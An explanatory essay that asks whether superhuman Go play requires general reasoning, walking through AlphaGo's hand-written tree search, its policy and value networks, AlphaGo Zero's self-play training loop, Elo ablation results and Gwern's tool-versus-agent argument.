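# Does a superhuman Go player need general reasoning? AlphaGo's hand-written search and what it shows about narrow AI systems

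## What would it mean for a Go program to need general reasoning?

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go and does nothing else. Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, built it. It beat two of the best players in the world, Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017. Programmers wrote its overall procedure by hand. This procedure is a search through possible continuations of the game, which uses trained neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions.

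That makes it a narrow system, meaning one that is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks. It is also superhuman, meaning reliably stronger than the best human players under stated match conditions. Superhuman play can still be far from perfect. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, points out that every game of perfect information has an optimal value function, which gives the outcome of any position when neither side errs. Nobody knows that function for Go on the full board, so a program that can beat every human can still misjudge some positions badly.

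Human champions reach the top partly through general reasoning, the ability to work out good answers in unfamiliar situations, including how to learn, what to practise and which methods to use. People answered the question of whether a program must have the same ability with some confidence long before any program played well. One problem with their answers is that "need" covers at least four different claims.

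### The rules and the size of the game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 crossing points of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) defines capture exactly. Two points are adjacent if they are neighbours along a grid line. Adjacent stones of one colour form a string, and an empty point next to a string is a liberty of that string. After placing a stone, a player removes every opposing string that has no liberties. To capture a lone stone in the middle of the board, the opponent must fill all four of its liberties.

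The object of Go is to control territory. In *The Mystery of Go*, an introduction to the game for *New Scientist*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) describes two nearly equivalent ways of counting it. Under the Chinese method, each side scores the points its stones occupy plus the empty points that touch only its own stones. An empty point inside a string is an eye, and a string with two eyes is safe for the rest of the game because the opponent cannot legally fill one while the other is open.

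Good also shows a ladder, a chase in which the attacker threatens capture at every move and the defender keeps escaping by one stone. The chase runs diagonally across the board, and a single distant stone in its path can give the defender the advantage. So although the rule of capture is local and mechanical, a stone's value may depend on something on the other side of the board.

Silver and colleagues estimate that Go has about 250 legal moves a turn and that a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) uses the same figures. A game with b legal moves a turn that lasts d moves can be played in roughly b^d ways, which is about 10^123 for chess and 10^360 for Go. A computer that had checked 10^18 sequences every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36 of them. *Learning to Play* (2026) estimates about 200 moves a turn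 and games closer to 250 moves long, which makes the number of possible games even larger.

There are too many Go positions to store a verdict for each one, even though many sequences lead to the same position. Tromp and Farnebäck counted about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, and the observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms.

Programs for other games had handled large trees by searching a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the positions they reached. In chess, even a crude count of the pieces gives a usable score. Counting stones doesn't work in Go, because all stones are alike and a large group may be alive or already doomed. Silver and colleagues note that scoring positions had led to superhuman play in chess, checkers and Othello, but that people believed this approach was intractable in Go. Go was hard as much because positions were difficult to judge as because the tree was large,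 and the need for judgment led people to suspect that Go would require something like human thought.

### What people expected

Good made the point about judgment early, writing that an experienced player often cannot explain convincingly to a beginner why one move is better than another. The player might say that a move looks influential, is too timid, or is too close to the enemy. Good wrote that getting a computer to play reasonably would mean having to "formalise the principles of good strategy, or to design a learning programme", and expected this to be harder than for chess.

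This claim is more modest than it may seem. Good was writing about a "reasonable game" and did not mention beating champions, and a program that learns need not reason about how to learn. The forecast has also aged well. For decades programmers mostly tried to formalise good play. According to *Learning to Play*, most early Go programs used rules of thumb to pick out a few likely moves and searched only among those. AlphaGo used learning to judge moves and positions. Good had remarked that a computer could use the qualitative judgments if somebody could express them in precise quantitative terms. A network that turns a position into an estimated chance of winning more or less expresses them that way, although no person wrote the terms down.

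Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made the bolder prediction, but about chess. Ernest Davis quotes it from Hofstadter's 1979 book in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter predicted that no program that only plays chess would be able to beat everyone. Programs that can beat anyone may come along, he wrote, but "they will not be exclusively chess programs". They will have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people, and one of them might turn down a game because it would rather discuss poetry. People cite this as a failed forecast, but Hofstadter headed it "Speculation". Applying it to Go is an extension, though a natural one, because most people thought Go was harder for machines than chess.

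Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, refuted Hofstadter's view that chess requires thought. He acknowledged this in February 1996, after the machine won the opening game of its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. "I used to think chess required thought," The Spokesman-Review quoted him as saying; he now realised that it did not. Kasparov recovered to win that match but lost the rematch in 1997.

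Davis, writing between the two matches, agreed that Hofstadter's prediction had failed. Deep Blue rested on "the narrowest possible principles" and could not have answered an elementary question about chess, such as what checkmate is. But Davis thought Hofstadter had been right about something deeper. Kasparov won the first match by stepping outside the game, finding where the machine was weak and steering play there. Even if a later program prevented this within a chess match, Davis argued, a reasoner who can take the higher-level view has adaptive powers that one without it lacks. Hofstadter's prediction did not distinguish how strongly a program plays from whether it can notice what kind of opponent it faces and change its approach. A program may play superbly without being able to adapt in this way.

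After Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, people placed the same hopes in Go. In 2002 ChessBase's *Forget chess* reported the computer designer Danny Hillis's suggestion that Go might be to the study of intuition what chess had been to the study of logic. David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading Go programs, expected a strong Go program to teach us more than chess had about making computers think like people. ChessBase disagreed and thought brute force would probably succeed first, as it had in chess. Neither prediction was quite right. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match against the European champion, Fan Hui, than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, so it hardly relied on brute force in the old sense. Silver and colleagues suggest that its method is "perhaps closer to how humans play", which is a much weaker claim than that it thinks like a person.

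People also misjudged the timing. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) describes human experts as still comfortably ahead, and when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, the common view was that a win over any professional was at least ten years away. But we can learn little from that mistake about what Go requires. To learn that, we need to be more specific about the reasoning Go was supposed to demand.

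### Learning to learn, choosing what to practise, redesigning the learner

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, wrote that even simple games call on learning from experience, induction, analogy, and the forming and testing of hypotheses, processes we regard as specifically human. His paper describes a device made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned noughts and crosses by trial and error. The device learned from experience, but nobody would say it used analogy. A machine can therefore play a game using only some of the processes a person uses, so it makes sense to consider each process separately. The computer scientist Susan Epstein makes a similar observation about stronger programs, which match or beat experts at many board games, whereas human players also plan, allocate their resources and combine several kinds of knowledge.

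Three abilities matter most here, because they concern how a player gets better, and each has a counterpart in machine learning research.

Meta-learning is learning, through training, a better way to learn new things. As a child, a professional Go player needed a teacher to go through a new corner opening move by move, and still forgot half of it. Twenty years later, she sees an unfamiliar one once, asks what each side gained and who has the next move, and can use it that evening. She knows more openings than she did, which is ordinary learning, but she has also become quicker at learning new ones. A program whose networks improve over millions of games has learned in the ordinary sense, but it may have used exactly the same update rule in the last game as in the first.

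In self-directed practice, the learner decides which positions, opponents or skills to work on next. Suppose the same professional loses three games in a month because she miscounts liberties in long fights. If she identifies the weakness herself and decides to spend a few weeks on capturing problems and games against sparring partners who like to fight, her practice is self-directed. Playing many games against oneself is also practice, but whether it is self-directed depends on who chose the opponents and starting positions.

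The human parallel is loosest for architecture search, which is automated search over designs for a network or learning system. A player cannot rewire her brain, but she can reorganise how she thinks at the board. A professional who tends to read out the first attractive move in depth, and to run short of time, may train herself to list several candidates before reading any of them. This changes how she uses her knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. The equivalent for a program involves deeper changes to its design, such as the number of layers in a network or the way signals pass between them.

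### Four readings of "need"

Somebody who says that superhuman Go needs one of these abilities could mean any of the following.

- The finished player must have it. A program without the ability could not play at superhuman strength, however it came to exist. Hofstadter's prediction was of this kind.
- Someone in the process must have it. The program itself may be a fixed and rather rigid thing, so long as the people who made it knew how to learn from failed attempts, what to train it on and how to design its networks.
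- Having it would help. A program with the ability would be stronger than one without it, or would reach the same strength with less data or computation.
- It would arise in training unasked. Nobody builds the ability in, but a network under enough pressure to win develops it anyway.

A single superhuman program that lacks general reasoning is enough to refute the claim that a superhuman Go player needs it. No such program can refute the claim that the process of creating one needs it, because capable people have been behind every Go program so far. When the DeepMind team found that one of AlphaGo's networks was memorising the results of its training games, they generated new games that prevented this. A learner in charge of its own practice would have had to spot the same fault itself. Showing that general reasoning helps requires comparing programs with and without it that use similar amounts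 of computation. Finding out whether it develops in training without being designed in requires examining what the trained network does, since the source code will not show it.

The last of these complicates the first. If training can produce an ability that nobody wrote, a player may have that ability even though its written program does not include it. AlphaGo's code contains no instruction to reason about how to learn, but that alone does not prove that AlphaGo can't do so. Each answer below is given with the reading it concerns.

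### The case that these abilities help

The strongest general argument that a superhuman Go player needs general reasoning comes from Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay disputes a safety proposal, unrelated to Go, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, calculating which action scores best and displaying the result, while a person decides whether to act. Gwern calls such a system a tool AI, and a system that takes actions itself an agent AI. Gwern's first objection is economic, since a human who must approve every step slows everything down. The second, which is the one that matters for Go, is that tools will be less intelligent than agents, even at pure prediction.

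The argument starts with the many decisions involved in learning. A network could choose which parts of the input to attend to and how long to work on an answer. Training requires choosing the size of each adjustment and which examples to train on, and someone has to decide what further data to collect. The network's design is also a set of choices. Gwern sees no difference in principle between tuning a numerical setting such as the learning rate and choosing the number of layers, except that people have usually found the second too hard to automate. The default for each choice is a fixed rule or a human guess. A system that learned to choose well would waste less effort, and Gwern cites many machine learning papers in which some version of this worked.

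The gain is easiest to see in the choice of data. Suppose a learner must find the cut-off on a line between 0 and 1, where points below it have one label and points above it have another. If the labelled points arrive at random, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the cut-off to within an error ε, or about a thousand for an error of 0.001. A learner that picks its own points can request the label at the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the cut-off, and repeat. It needs only ten labels for the same error, because the number grows with log(1/ε). Gwern reports this improvement from a survey of the field as a result for a toy problem, and real problems seldom divide so neatly. The reason for the improvement carries over better, since a learner could already have predicted most examples but may learn a great deal from one in an unexplored region.

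In the essay, Gwern imagines training a Go program on randomly generated boards, using random play to judge which moves are good. Gwern expects it to do much worse than a program trained on positions from human games, because good positions are a tiny fraction of all positions and a learner has to use what it already knows to stay near them. Gwern also discusses AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and then played against itself, where it could explore tactics and positions absent from human records. Gwern credits self-play with raising it from professional to superhuman level.

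The AlphaGo example supports only part of the essay's thesis. In self-play the program chose its moves, but people chose everything else about its practice, including the rule that its opponent would be a randomly picked earlier version of itself. The example is therefore evidence that learning by acting works better than learning only from records, but it doesn't show whether a program gains by directing its own practice.

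Gwern also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to simply report its answer, as a tool does, so its options include everything a tool can do. Adding options can't make the best available result worse. Gwern's conditions are that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploration to outweigh the losses.

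This argument is logically sound, but it proves rather little. "Match or exceed" allows for a tie, as Gwern acknowledges, and the proof covers only the best that each kind of system could achieve, not what a particular training run will find. Gwern grants that the more flexible systems are harder to build, can need far more computation to train, and use up data in learning to make the extra choices. Gwern expects their advantage to show in the long run, as data and hardware grow. But Gwern's further reading also includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern summarizes as arguing that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

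Gwern's conclusion also does not by itself support a claim about general reasoning. A routine that picks informative training examples or tests different numbers of layers can be as narrow as the network it improves. One could give every decision on Gwern's list to a separate specialised optimiser and get a better Go program that still could not reason about anything else.

But the main limit of this argument is that it applies only to the third reading, on which the abilities would help. Superhuman play means playing better than human champions, and that standard doesn't depend on how strong the best possible program would be. A program with a fixed training schedule and a network that people designed may comfortably meet it, even if a program that managed its own learning would play better still or need fewer games to reach that level.

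## How does AlphaGo choose a move?

AlphaGo chooses a move by simulating continuations of the game and then playing the move it has tried most often. Two kinds of neural network guide this search. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability of being worth playing, and a value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. People wrote the steps of the search by hand, and training changes only the networks.

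By 2017, DeepMind had greatly simplified the design. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use a single network and train without human games. The system that beat Fan Hui in 2015 is more complicated but easier to understand, because a separate part does each job.

### The learned parts of the 2016 system

Silver and colleagues trained a policy network to predict a human player's next move. They used about 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, taken from games by players near the top of its ranking scale. For each position, training adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the human's move slightly more probable. After three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), the network picked the expert's move 57% of the time in positions it had not trained on. The best result from any other group was 44.4%. This training did not take into account who won, so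 the network learned strong players' bad habits as well as their good ones.

The network's input was a stack of 48 grids the size of the board. People chose what went into them, so the network did not have to work everything out from the stones. Some grids gave the liberties of each string, or how many stones a move would capture. Two others marked the moves that would capture or save stones in a ladder, which ordinary code had found by following the ladder to its end. The extra information helped only a little, since a network given just the stones and the recent moves still predicted 55.7% of expert moves.

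The team then made a copy of the network and improved it through self-play against its own earlier versions. If the copy won a game, an update raised the probability of every move it had made. If it lost, the update lowered them all. In symbols, the change to the weights ρ is proportional to

z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where p(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to move a in position s, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is a blunt way of assigning credit, since a superb move in a lost game gets the same penalty as the blunder that lost it. But good moves turn up in wins more often than in losses, and over more than a million games most of the errors cancel out. After a day of this, the improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original.

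Nobody knows the results of perfect play, so Silver and colleagues trained the value network to predict how often a player wins from a position when the improved policy network plays both sides. For each training example, the imitation network played a game up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one legal move at random, and the improved network played both sides to the end. They kept only the position just after the random move and the final result, and repeated this 30 million times. Taking a single position from each game stopped the network from memorising games, which had been a problem in their first attempt, and the random move added variety.

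The remaining part is a much cruder policy for finishing games quickly. Earlier Go programs judged a position largely by rollouts, which means playing on to the end with fast, rough moves and checking who won. The policy network is too slow for this because it takes about 3 milliseconds to choose a move, so AlphaGo has a separate rollout policy that takes 2 microseconds. This policy chooses moves using small patterns of stones around the previous move and the candidate move, along with a few hand-written features. It picks the expert's move only 24.2% of the time, but it is fast enough to play about a thousand complete games a second from an empty board on one processor thread.

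### One simulation in four steps

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible continuations, spending more effort on the moves that look best so far. The root is the current board position, and each branch is a move leading to a new position. For each move, the program stores the policy network's probability, the number of times the search has visited the move, and the average value of the positions it has led to. The search makes many passes through the tree, called simulations, each with four steps.

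1. Select. Starting at the root, the search follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches the edge of the tree. The score comes from a formula that combines the three stored numbers.
2. Expand. The search adds a new position to the tree, and the policy network gives a probability to each legal move there. Because the network is slow, the 2016 system waited until a position had received about 40 visits before doing this.
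3. Evaluate. The value network estimates who is winning at the edge of the tree, and a rollout plays the game out from the same place. AlphaGo takes the average of the two. More generally, the combined value is (1 − λ)v + λz, where v is the network's estimate, z is the result of the rollout and λ is a weight that people can choose. AlphaGo used λ = 0.5.
4. Back up. The search returns along the path it took. It adds one to the visit count of each move on the path and includes the new value in that move's average.

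The search calculates each average from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. On the opponent's turn, it therefore follows replies that are good for the opponent, and the average for a trap that works only against a foolish reply soon falls.

When the time for the move runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which is not always the one with the highest average. A high average from only a few visits may be luck, but the search visits a move thousands of times only if it keeps scoring well. AlphaGo also keeps the part of the tree below the move it played and reuses it in the next search.

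AlphaGo played better when its search took suggestions from the policy network that imitated people than from the one improved by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on a single best one. This makes sense because the search can quickly check and drop a mediocre move, but it may take a very long time to find a good move if the network gives it a very low probability. AlphaGo therefore does not use the self-play network during its games, but that network generated the games used to train the value network.

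### The selection formula

In the selection step, each move from the current position gets the score

score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. P is the policy network's probability for the move. The total visits are the number of visits so far to all the moves available from this position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus that favors moves with a high P and few visits so far.

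Suppose c is 1, values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and the search has visited three moves a total of 15 times. The square root of 15 is about 3.87, so move A's bonus is 0.6 × 3.87 / 11, or about 0.21, and its score is 0.71.

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Score | Visits after one more simulation | New Q | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
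| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

B has the highest score, so the search follows that branch to a new position, which it evaluates at only 0.30. B's average falls to (4 × 0.55 + 0.30) / 5 = 0.50, and its bonus shrinks because it now has five visits. A's bonus rises slightly because the total number of visits has risen to 16. A now scores 0.72 and B scores 0.70, so the next simulation will go to A.

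B had looked like the best move after only four visits, and one bad result was enough to make the search switch to another move. If the next visit to A returns 0.50, the two moves will tie, because 0.6/12 equals 0.3/6. When two moves have the same Q, the formula keeps P/(1 + visits) about equal between them, so they receive visits roughly in proportion to the policy network's probabilities. Differences in Q shift visits away from those proportions, and they matter more as the search goes on. If every move in the table had a hundred times as many visits, the bonuses would be only about a tenth as large, and Q would decide nearly every visit.

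AlphaGo counted a loss as −1 and a win as +1, and it used c = 5 against Fan Hui, which is equivalent to c = 2.5 on the table's scale. It therefore explored more than the example suggests, although it would have ranked these three moves in the same order.

The formula also allows the search to select a move that the policy network rated as unlikely. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators, almost all of whom said that no human would play it. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that the engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000, based on the imitation network. A move with such a small P gets almost no bonus at first. But until the search tries the move, its bonus is c · P · √(total visits), which grows as the search visits other moves. With c = 5, a probability of 1 in 10,000 gives a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 visits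 to the position, and 0.5 after a million. Once the search tries the move, good evaluations raise its Q and bring it more visits, so it can end up with the most visits despite its low P.

### One network and no human games

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, which does not use most of these parts. It has one network that outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the result, v. The two outputs share all but the last few layers. Sharing saves computation, and they argue that it also pushes the network towards a common representation of the position that is useful for both outputs.

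AlphaGo Zero's input is also much simpler. Sixteen of its 17 grids mark where each player's stones are now and where they were on the previous seven turns, and the last one gives the colour to play. The network needs the history because Go forbids some repetitions, which can't be detected from the current stones alone. None of the grids marks liberties or ladders.

AlphaGo Zero's search is also simpler. It has no rollouts, so the value of a new position is just v. It adds every position to the tree the first time it reaches it. The selection formula is almost the same as AlphaGo's. AlphaGo Zero also considers every legal move, including those that fill in the player's own eyes. Such moves are nearly always terrible, and all previous programs had hand-written rules against them.

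The paper lists the Go knowledge that remained. The program has the rules, which it needs to work out what the board looks like after each imagined move. It has a scoring method that gives a definite result for any final position. The network's shape fits the board's grid. Turning or reflecting a Go position doesn't change who is winning, and the program uses this to multiply its training data and to vary its evaluations during the search.

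AlphaZero removed the last of these because the same design had to play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and reflecting a chess position changes it (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Each game had its own trained network, but all three used the same search settings, apart from the amount of random noise that encourages exploration. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It used a lot of hardware, including 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the training games, so the score is not a clean comparison of the two designs. Both programs had to be given the rules, but their successor, MuZero, learned to plan without them.

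### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero starts with random weights, so its first games are random play. It improves by repeating a cycle in which the network trains on the search's results and the better network makes the search stronger.

The program plays games against itself and runs a search of 1,600 simulations before every move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search converts its visit counts into a list of probabilities, π, so a move with half the visits gets a probability of 0.5. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks its move at random according to π so that the games vary. After that it plays the most visited move. When the game is over, the rules determine the winner. Each position can then serve as a training example with two targets, π and z, where z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

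Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network's estimate v is close to the actual result. The second, a sum over all moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. The last term uses a small constant k to discourage large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising its examples.

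Suppose the raw network (the trained network without search) gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search divides 1,600 visits among them as 400, 1,100 and 100, so π is about 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06. The second term of the loss is then about 1.10, and it would fall to 0.78 if the network's probabilities matched π exactly. Training therefore moves probability from A to B. If the network also gave the position a v of 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the first term would be (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training would lower v for that position.

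This works because the search usually picks better moves than the raw network. The network assigns probabilities to moves without looking ahead, and the search tests them against what happens several moves later. Silver and colleagues therefore call MCTS a "powerful policy improvement operator". Once the network has learned to imitate the search, its probabilities are about as good as the earlier search's results, and a new search that starts from them can produce even better results.

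Training the network on the result of each game matters as much as training it to imitate the search. Without the results, the network's and the search's estimates could come to match and still be wrong about who was winning. At the start of training, neither of the network's outputs means anything, but each finished game has a real winner, which the value estimate can be trained to predict.

The loop also assigns credit more precisely than the 2016 system, in which a lost game counted against every move the losing network had made. In AlphaGo Zero, the game's result trains only the value estimate, while the moves the search favoured in each position train the move probabilities. If the search finds a superb move in a game that the player later loses, the network still learns to play it. David Silver, who led the work, said in an online question session that this approach appeared to be much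 more stable than the usual trial-and-error training methods. Earlier research had suggested that self-play might make a program cycle through the same strategies or forget what it had learned, but the team saw neither problem.

People also wrote several rules to guide the training loop. After every 1,000 updates, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it for generating training games only if it won more than 55% of the 400. At the root of each search, the program mixed the network's probabilities with random noise in a ratio of three to one, so that it would occasionally try moves to which the network gave low probabilities. AlphaZero kept the noise but dropped the test matches and always used the latest network to generate games.

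AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After three hours it played greedily for captures, as human beginners do. After 19 hours its play took account of which groups live and die, and of influence and territory. By 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several fights going on at once. Human beginners learn about ladders almost at once, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only much later in training. Earlier versions got their ladder readings from hand-written code.

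After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, under the conditions of that match. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player became the stronger of the two within a day of training. Human games were evidently a useful short cut to strong play, but not a necessary one.

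### The matches of 2015 to 2017

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui five games to none in their formal match in October 2015. Fan chose the time limits, which gave each player an hour followed by three periods of 30 seconds. They also played five faster, informal games, and Fan won two of them. For this match, AlphaGo ran on many machines, with a total of 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul, losing the fourth. Each player had two hours, plus three 60-second overtime periods. This version of AlphaGo used larger networks and ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. The team had also started to train the value network on fast games that AlphaGo played using both its networks and its search, repeating the process several times. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes this as a first step towards its own training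 loop.

The next version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. That May, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none in Wuzhen, China. Master had AlphaGo Zero's network design and training method, but it began by learning from human games and kept the hand-made input features and the rollouts. AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training with a larger network, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

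Hardware does not explain the improvement, because the later versions used much less of it. According to Google's account of *day 1* of the Ke Jie match, AlphaGo ran on a single machine with a tenth of the computing power it had used against Lee. Andy Okun, reporting for the American Go Association, writes that this machine had one TPU, while Silver and colleagues say Master used four. Both figures are far below the 48 used against Lee in Seoul. Okun also reports that the version that played Lee looked about 50 moves ahead and studied 100,000 moves a second.

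### What people wrote and what training supplied

The table below shows which parts of these programs came from people and which from training. Some of the numbers came from an optimiser, a separate program that tries out different settings.

| Part | What people wrote | What training or tuning supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and scoring | All of it | Nothing |
| Tree search | The four steps, and the rule that the most visited move is played | An optimiser tuned some of the settings |
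| Selection formula | The formula itself | P, and the evaluations that make up Q |
| Suggesting moves | The layers of the network and the form of its input | The weights, learned from human games in 2016 and from the search's choices in AlphaGo Zero |
| Judging positions | The layers of the network and the form of its input | The weights, learned from the results of self-play |
| Rollouts (not in AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero) | The kinds of pattern to look for | How much each pattern counts, learned from human games |
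| Training loop | The update rules, the choice of opponents and the tests for new networks | Nothing |
| Time management | When to spend extra time, and a formula for the time per move | An optimiser tuned the numbers in the formula |
| Resigning (2016) | The rule to resign below a 10% chance of winning | The estimate of that chance |

AlphaGo decided how long to think by following rules that people had set, although this looks like the kind of decision that takes general reasoning. A human champion may notice that a position is critical and slow down. According to the 2016 paper, AlphaGo's rules were shaped so that it used most of its time in the middle of the game. It also kept searching while the opponent was thinking, and it extended the search if the most visited move was not the one with the highest average value. This last rule responds to something like doubt, which may make it look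 as if the program has realised that the position is difficult. People decided in advance what would count as doubt and what to do about it, and AlphaGo could not revise either decision.

AlphaGo's written and learned parts are not fully separate, because the DeepMind team used an optimiser to set some of the program's numbers. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) describes how the team did this repeatedly, tuning between three and ten numbers at a time, including those in the formula for search time. They had first tried changing one setting at a time and playing test games with each value, which would have taken 8.3 days for six settings with five possible values each. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the win rate and uses it to decide which combination to test next. The paper calls the method a significant factor in AlphaGo's strength against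 Lee Sedol.

So a machine did make some of the decisions about how AlphaGo should work. This is a small example of what Gwern's argument predicts, since the automatically chosen settings made the program stronger than human guesses had. But it involved little general reasoning. The optimiser only adjusted numbers that engineers had chosen for it. People proposed a new selection formula and decided that rollouts were unnecessary, which the optimiser could not have done. AlphaGo itself took no part in the tuning and played with whatever settings it got. The settings also didn't have to be tailored closely to Go, since AlphaZero used one set for three different games.

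Lee Sedol said after the 37th move that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but now believed it was creative. Dean quotes a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and she basically agrees, since it combined existing methods at a very large scale. The engineer's description fits the parts of AlphaGo that people wrote. The search repeats the same four steps in every position, and none of them is for choosing a better kind of search, deciding what the program should practise or finding a way to learn faster. The description fits the networks less well, because they contain millions of weights that nobody wrote.

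## How much of its strength comes from the search?

In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero's neural network was about as strong as a good professional when it played without search, and the full program with search was far stronger than any human. But the network had learned by imitating the moves the search chose, so some of its own strength also came from search.

Both AlphaGo papers give strength as an Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. A player whose rating is d points lower than the opponent's should win a fraction

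1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of their games. That is about 24% for a gap of 200 points and 9% for a gap of 400.

### What each part added in 2016

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo that lacked one or more parts. Each version had five seconds a move on a machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Versions that searched without the policy network took their move suggestions from a much simpler policy based on small patterns of stones.

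| Version | Source of suggested moves | How it judged positions | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| No value network | Policy network | Rollouts | 2,416 |
| No rollouts | Policy network | Value network | 2,177 |
| No policy network | Simple patterns | Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Value network only | Simple patterns | Value network | 1,655 |
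| Policy network only, no search | Policy network | It didn't | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | Simple patterns | Rollouts | 1,457 |

The best earlier program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929. Each of AlphaGo's three parts is rated lower than that on its own, but any two together are rated higher. The policy network playing without a search should win about one game in 2,700 against the full program.

Removing the rollouts weakened AlphaGo more than removing the value network did, which is odd given that AlphaGo Zero later played much better without rollouts. The likely explanation is that the 2016 value network was not yet very good, and the rollouts corrected some of its mistakes.

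These ratings only summarize the results, and they sometimes fit badly. They imply that the policy network without a search should win about 4% of its games against the version that searches without the policy network. It won 48%, although they played so few games that the true figure could be from about 33% to 65%. So a network that does not look ahead roughly matched a search with poor move suggestions. The version of the network that had improved through self-play also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

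The team also varied the amount of search while keeping the networks the same, and found that more search kept raising the rating, but each doubling raised it less. With two seconds a move and 8 GPUs, going from one search thread to 40 raised the rating from 2,203 to 2,890. Spreading the search over many machines with 176 GPUs raised it to 3,140, and going on to 280 GPUs added only another 28 points.

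### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

In the tournament for the AlphaGo Zero paper, the raw network was rated 3,055 and the full program, with five seconds a move, was rated 5,185. With a gap of 2,130 points, the raw network should win about one game in 211,000. Silver and colleagues print the Elo formula with e in place of 10, which would raise that to about one in 200. But they state that a 200-point gap means a 75% chance of winning, and only the version with 10 comes close to that.

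Checking odds of one in 211,000 directly would take too many games, so the rating program calculates them from games against players of intermediate strength. This method relies on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more reliably. The 2016 results show that this assumption can fail. Even if the rating gap were off by several hundred points, the raw network would still have almost no chance.

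The raw network was strong by human standards. Fan Hui was rated 2,908 when DeepMind submitted the 2016 paper. The version of AlphaGo that beat him was rated 3,144, and the raw network should win more than a third of its games against that version. The version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739. Lee won one of their five games, which suggests a rating about 240 points lower, near 3,500, though five games give only a rough estimate. At that rating, Lee would have lost to the raw network about 7% of the time.

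In 2017 the raw network was not superhuman, but searching during the game raised the program's rating by more than 2,000 Elo points, which put it well above the best humans. This matters for whether superhuman play needs general reasoning, because the search is a fixed procedure and the network's weights do not change during a game.

### Search during training

The raw network can play at professional strength without searching during a game because the program searched extensively during training. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million training games against itself, using 1,600 simulations a move. At about 150 moves a game, that is some 7 trillion simulations.

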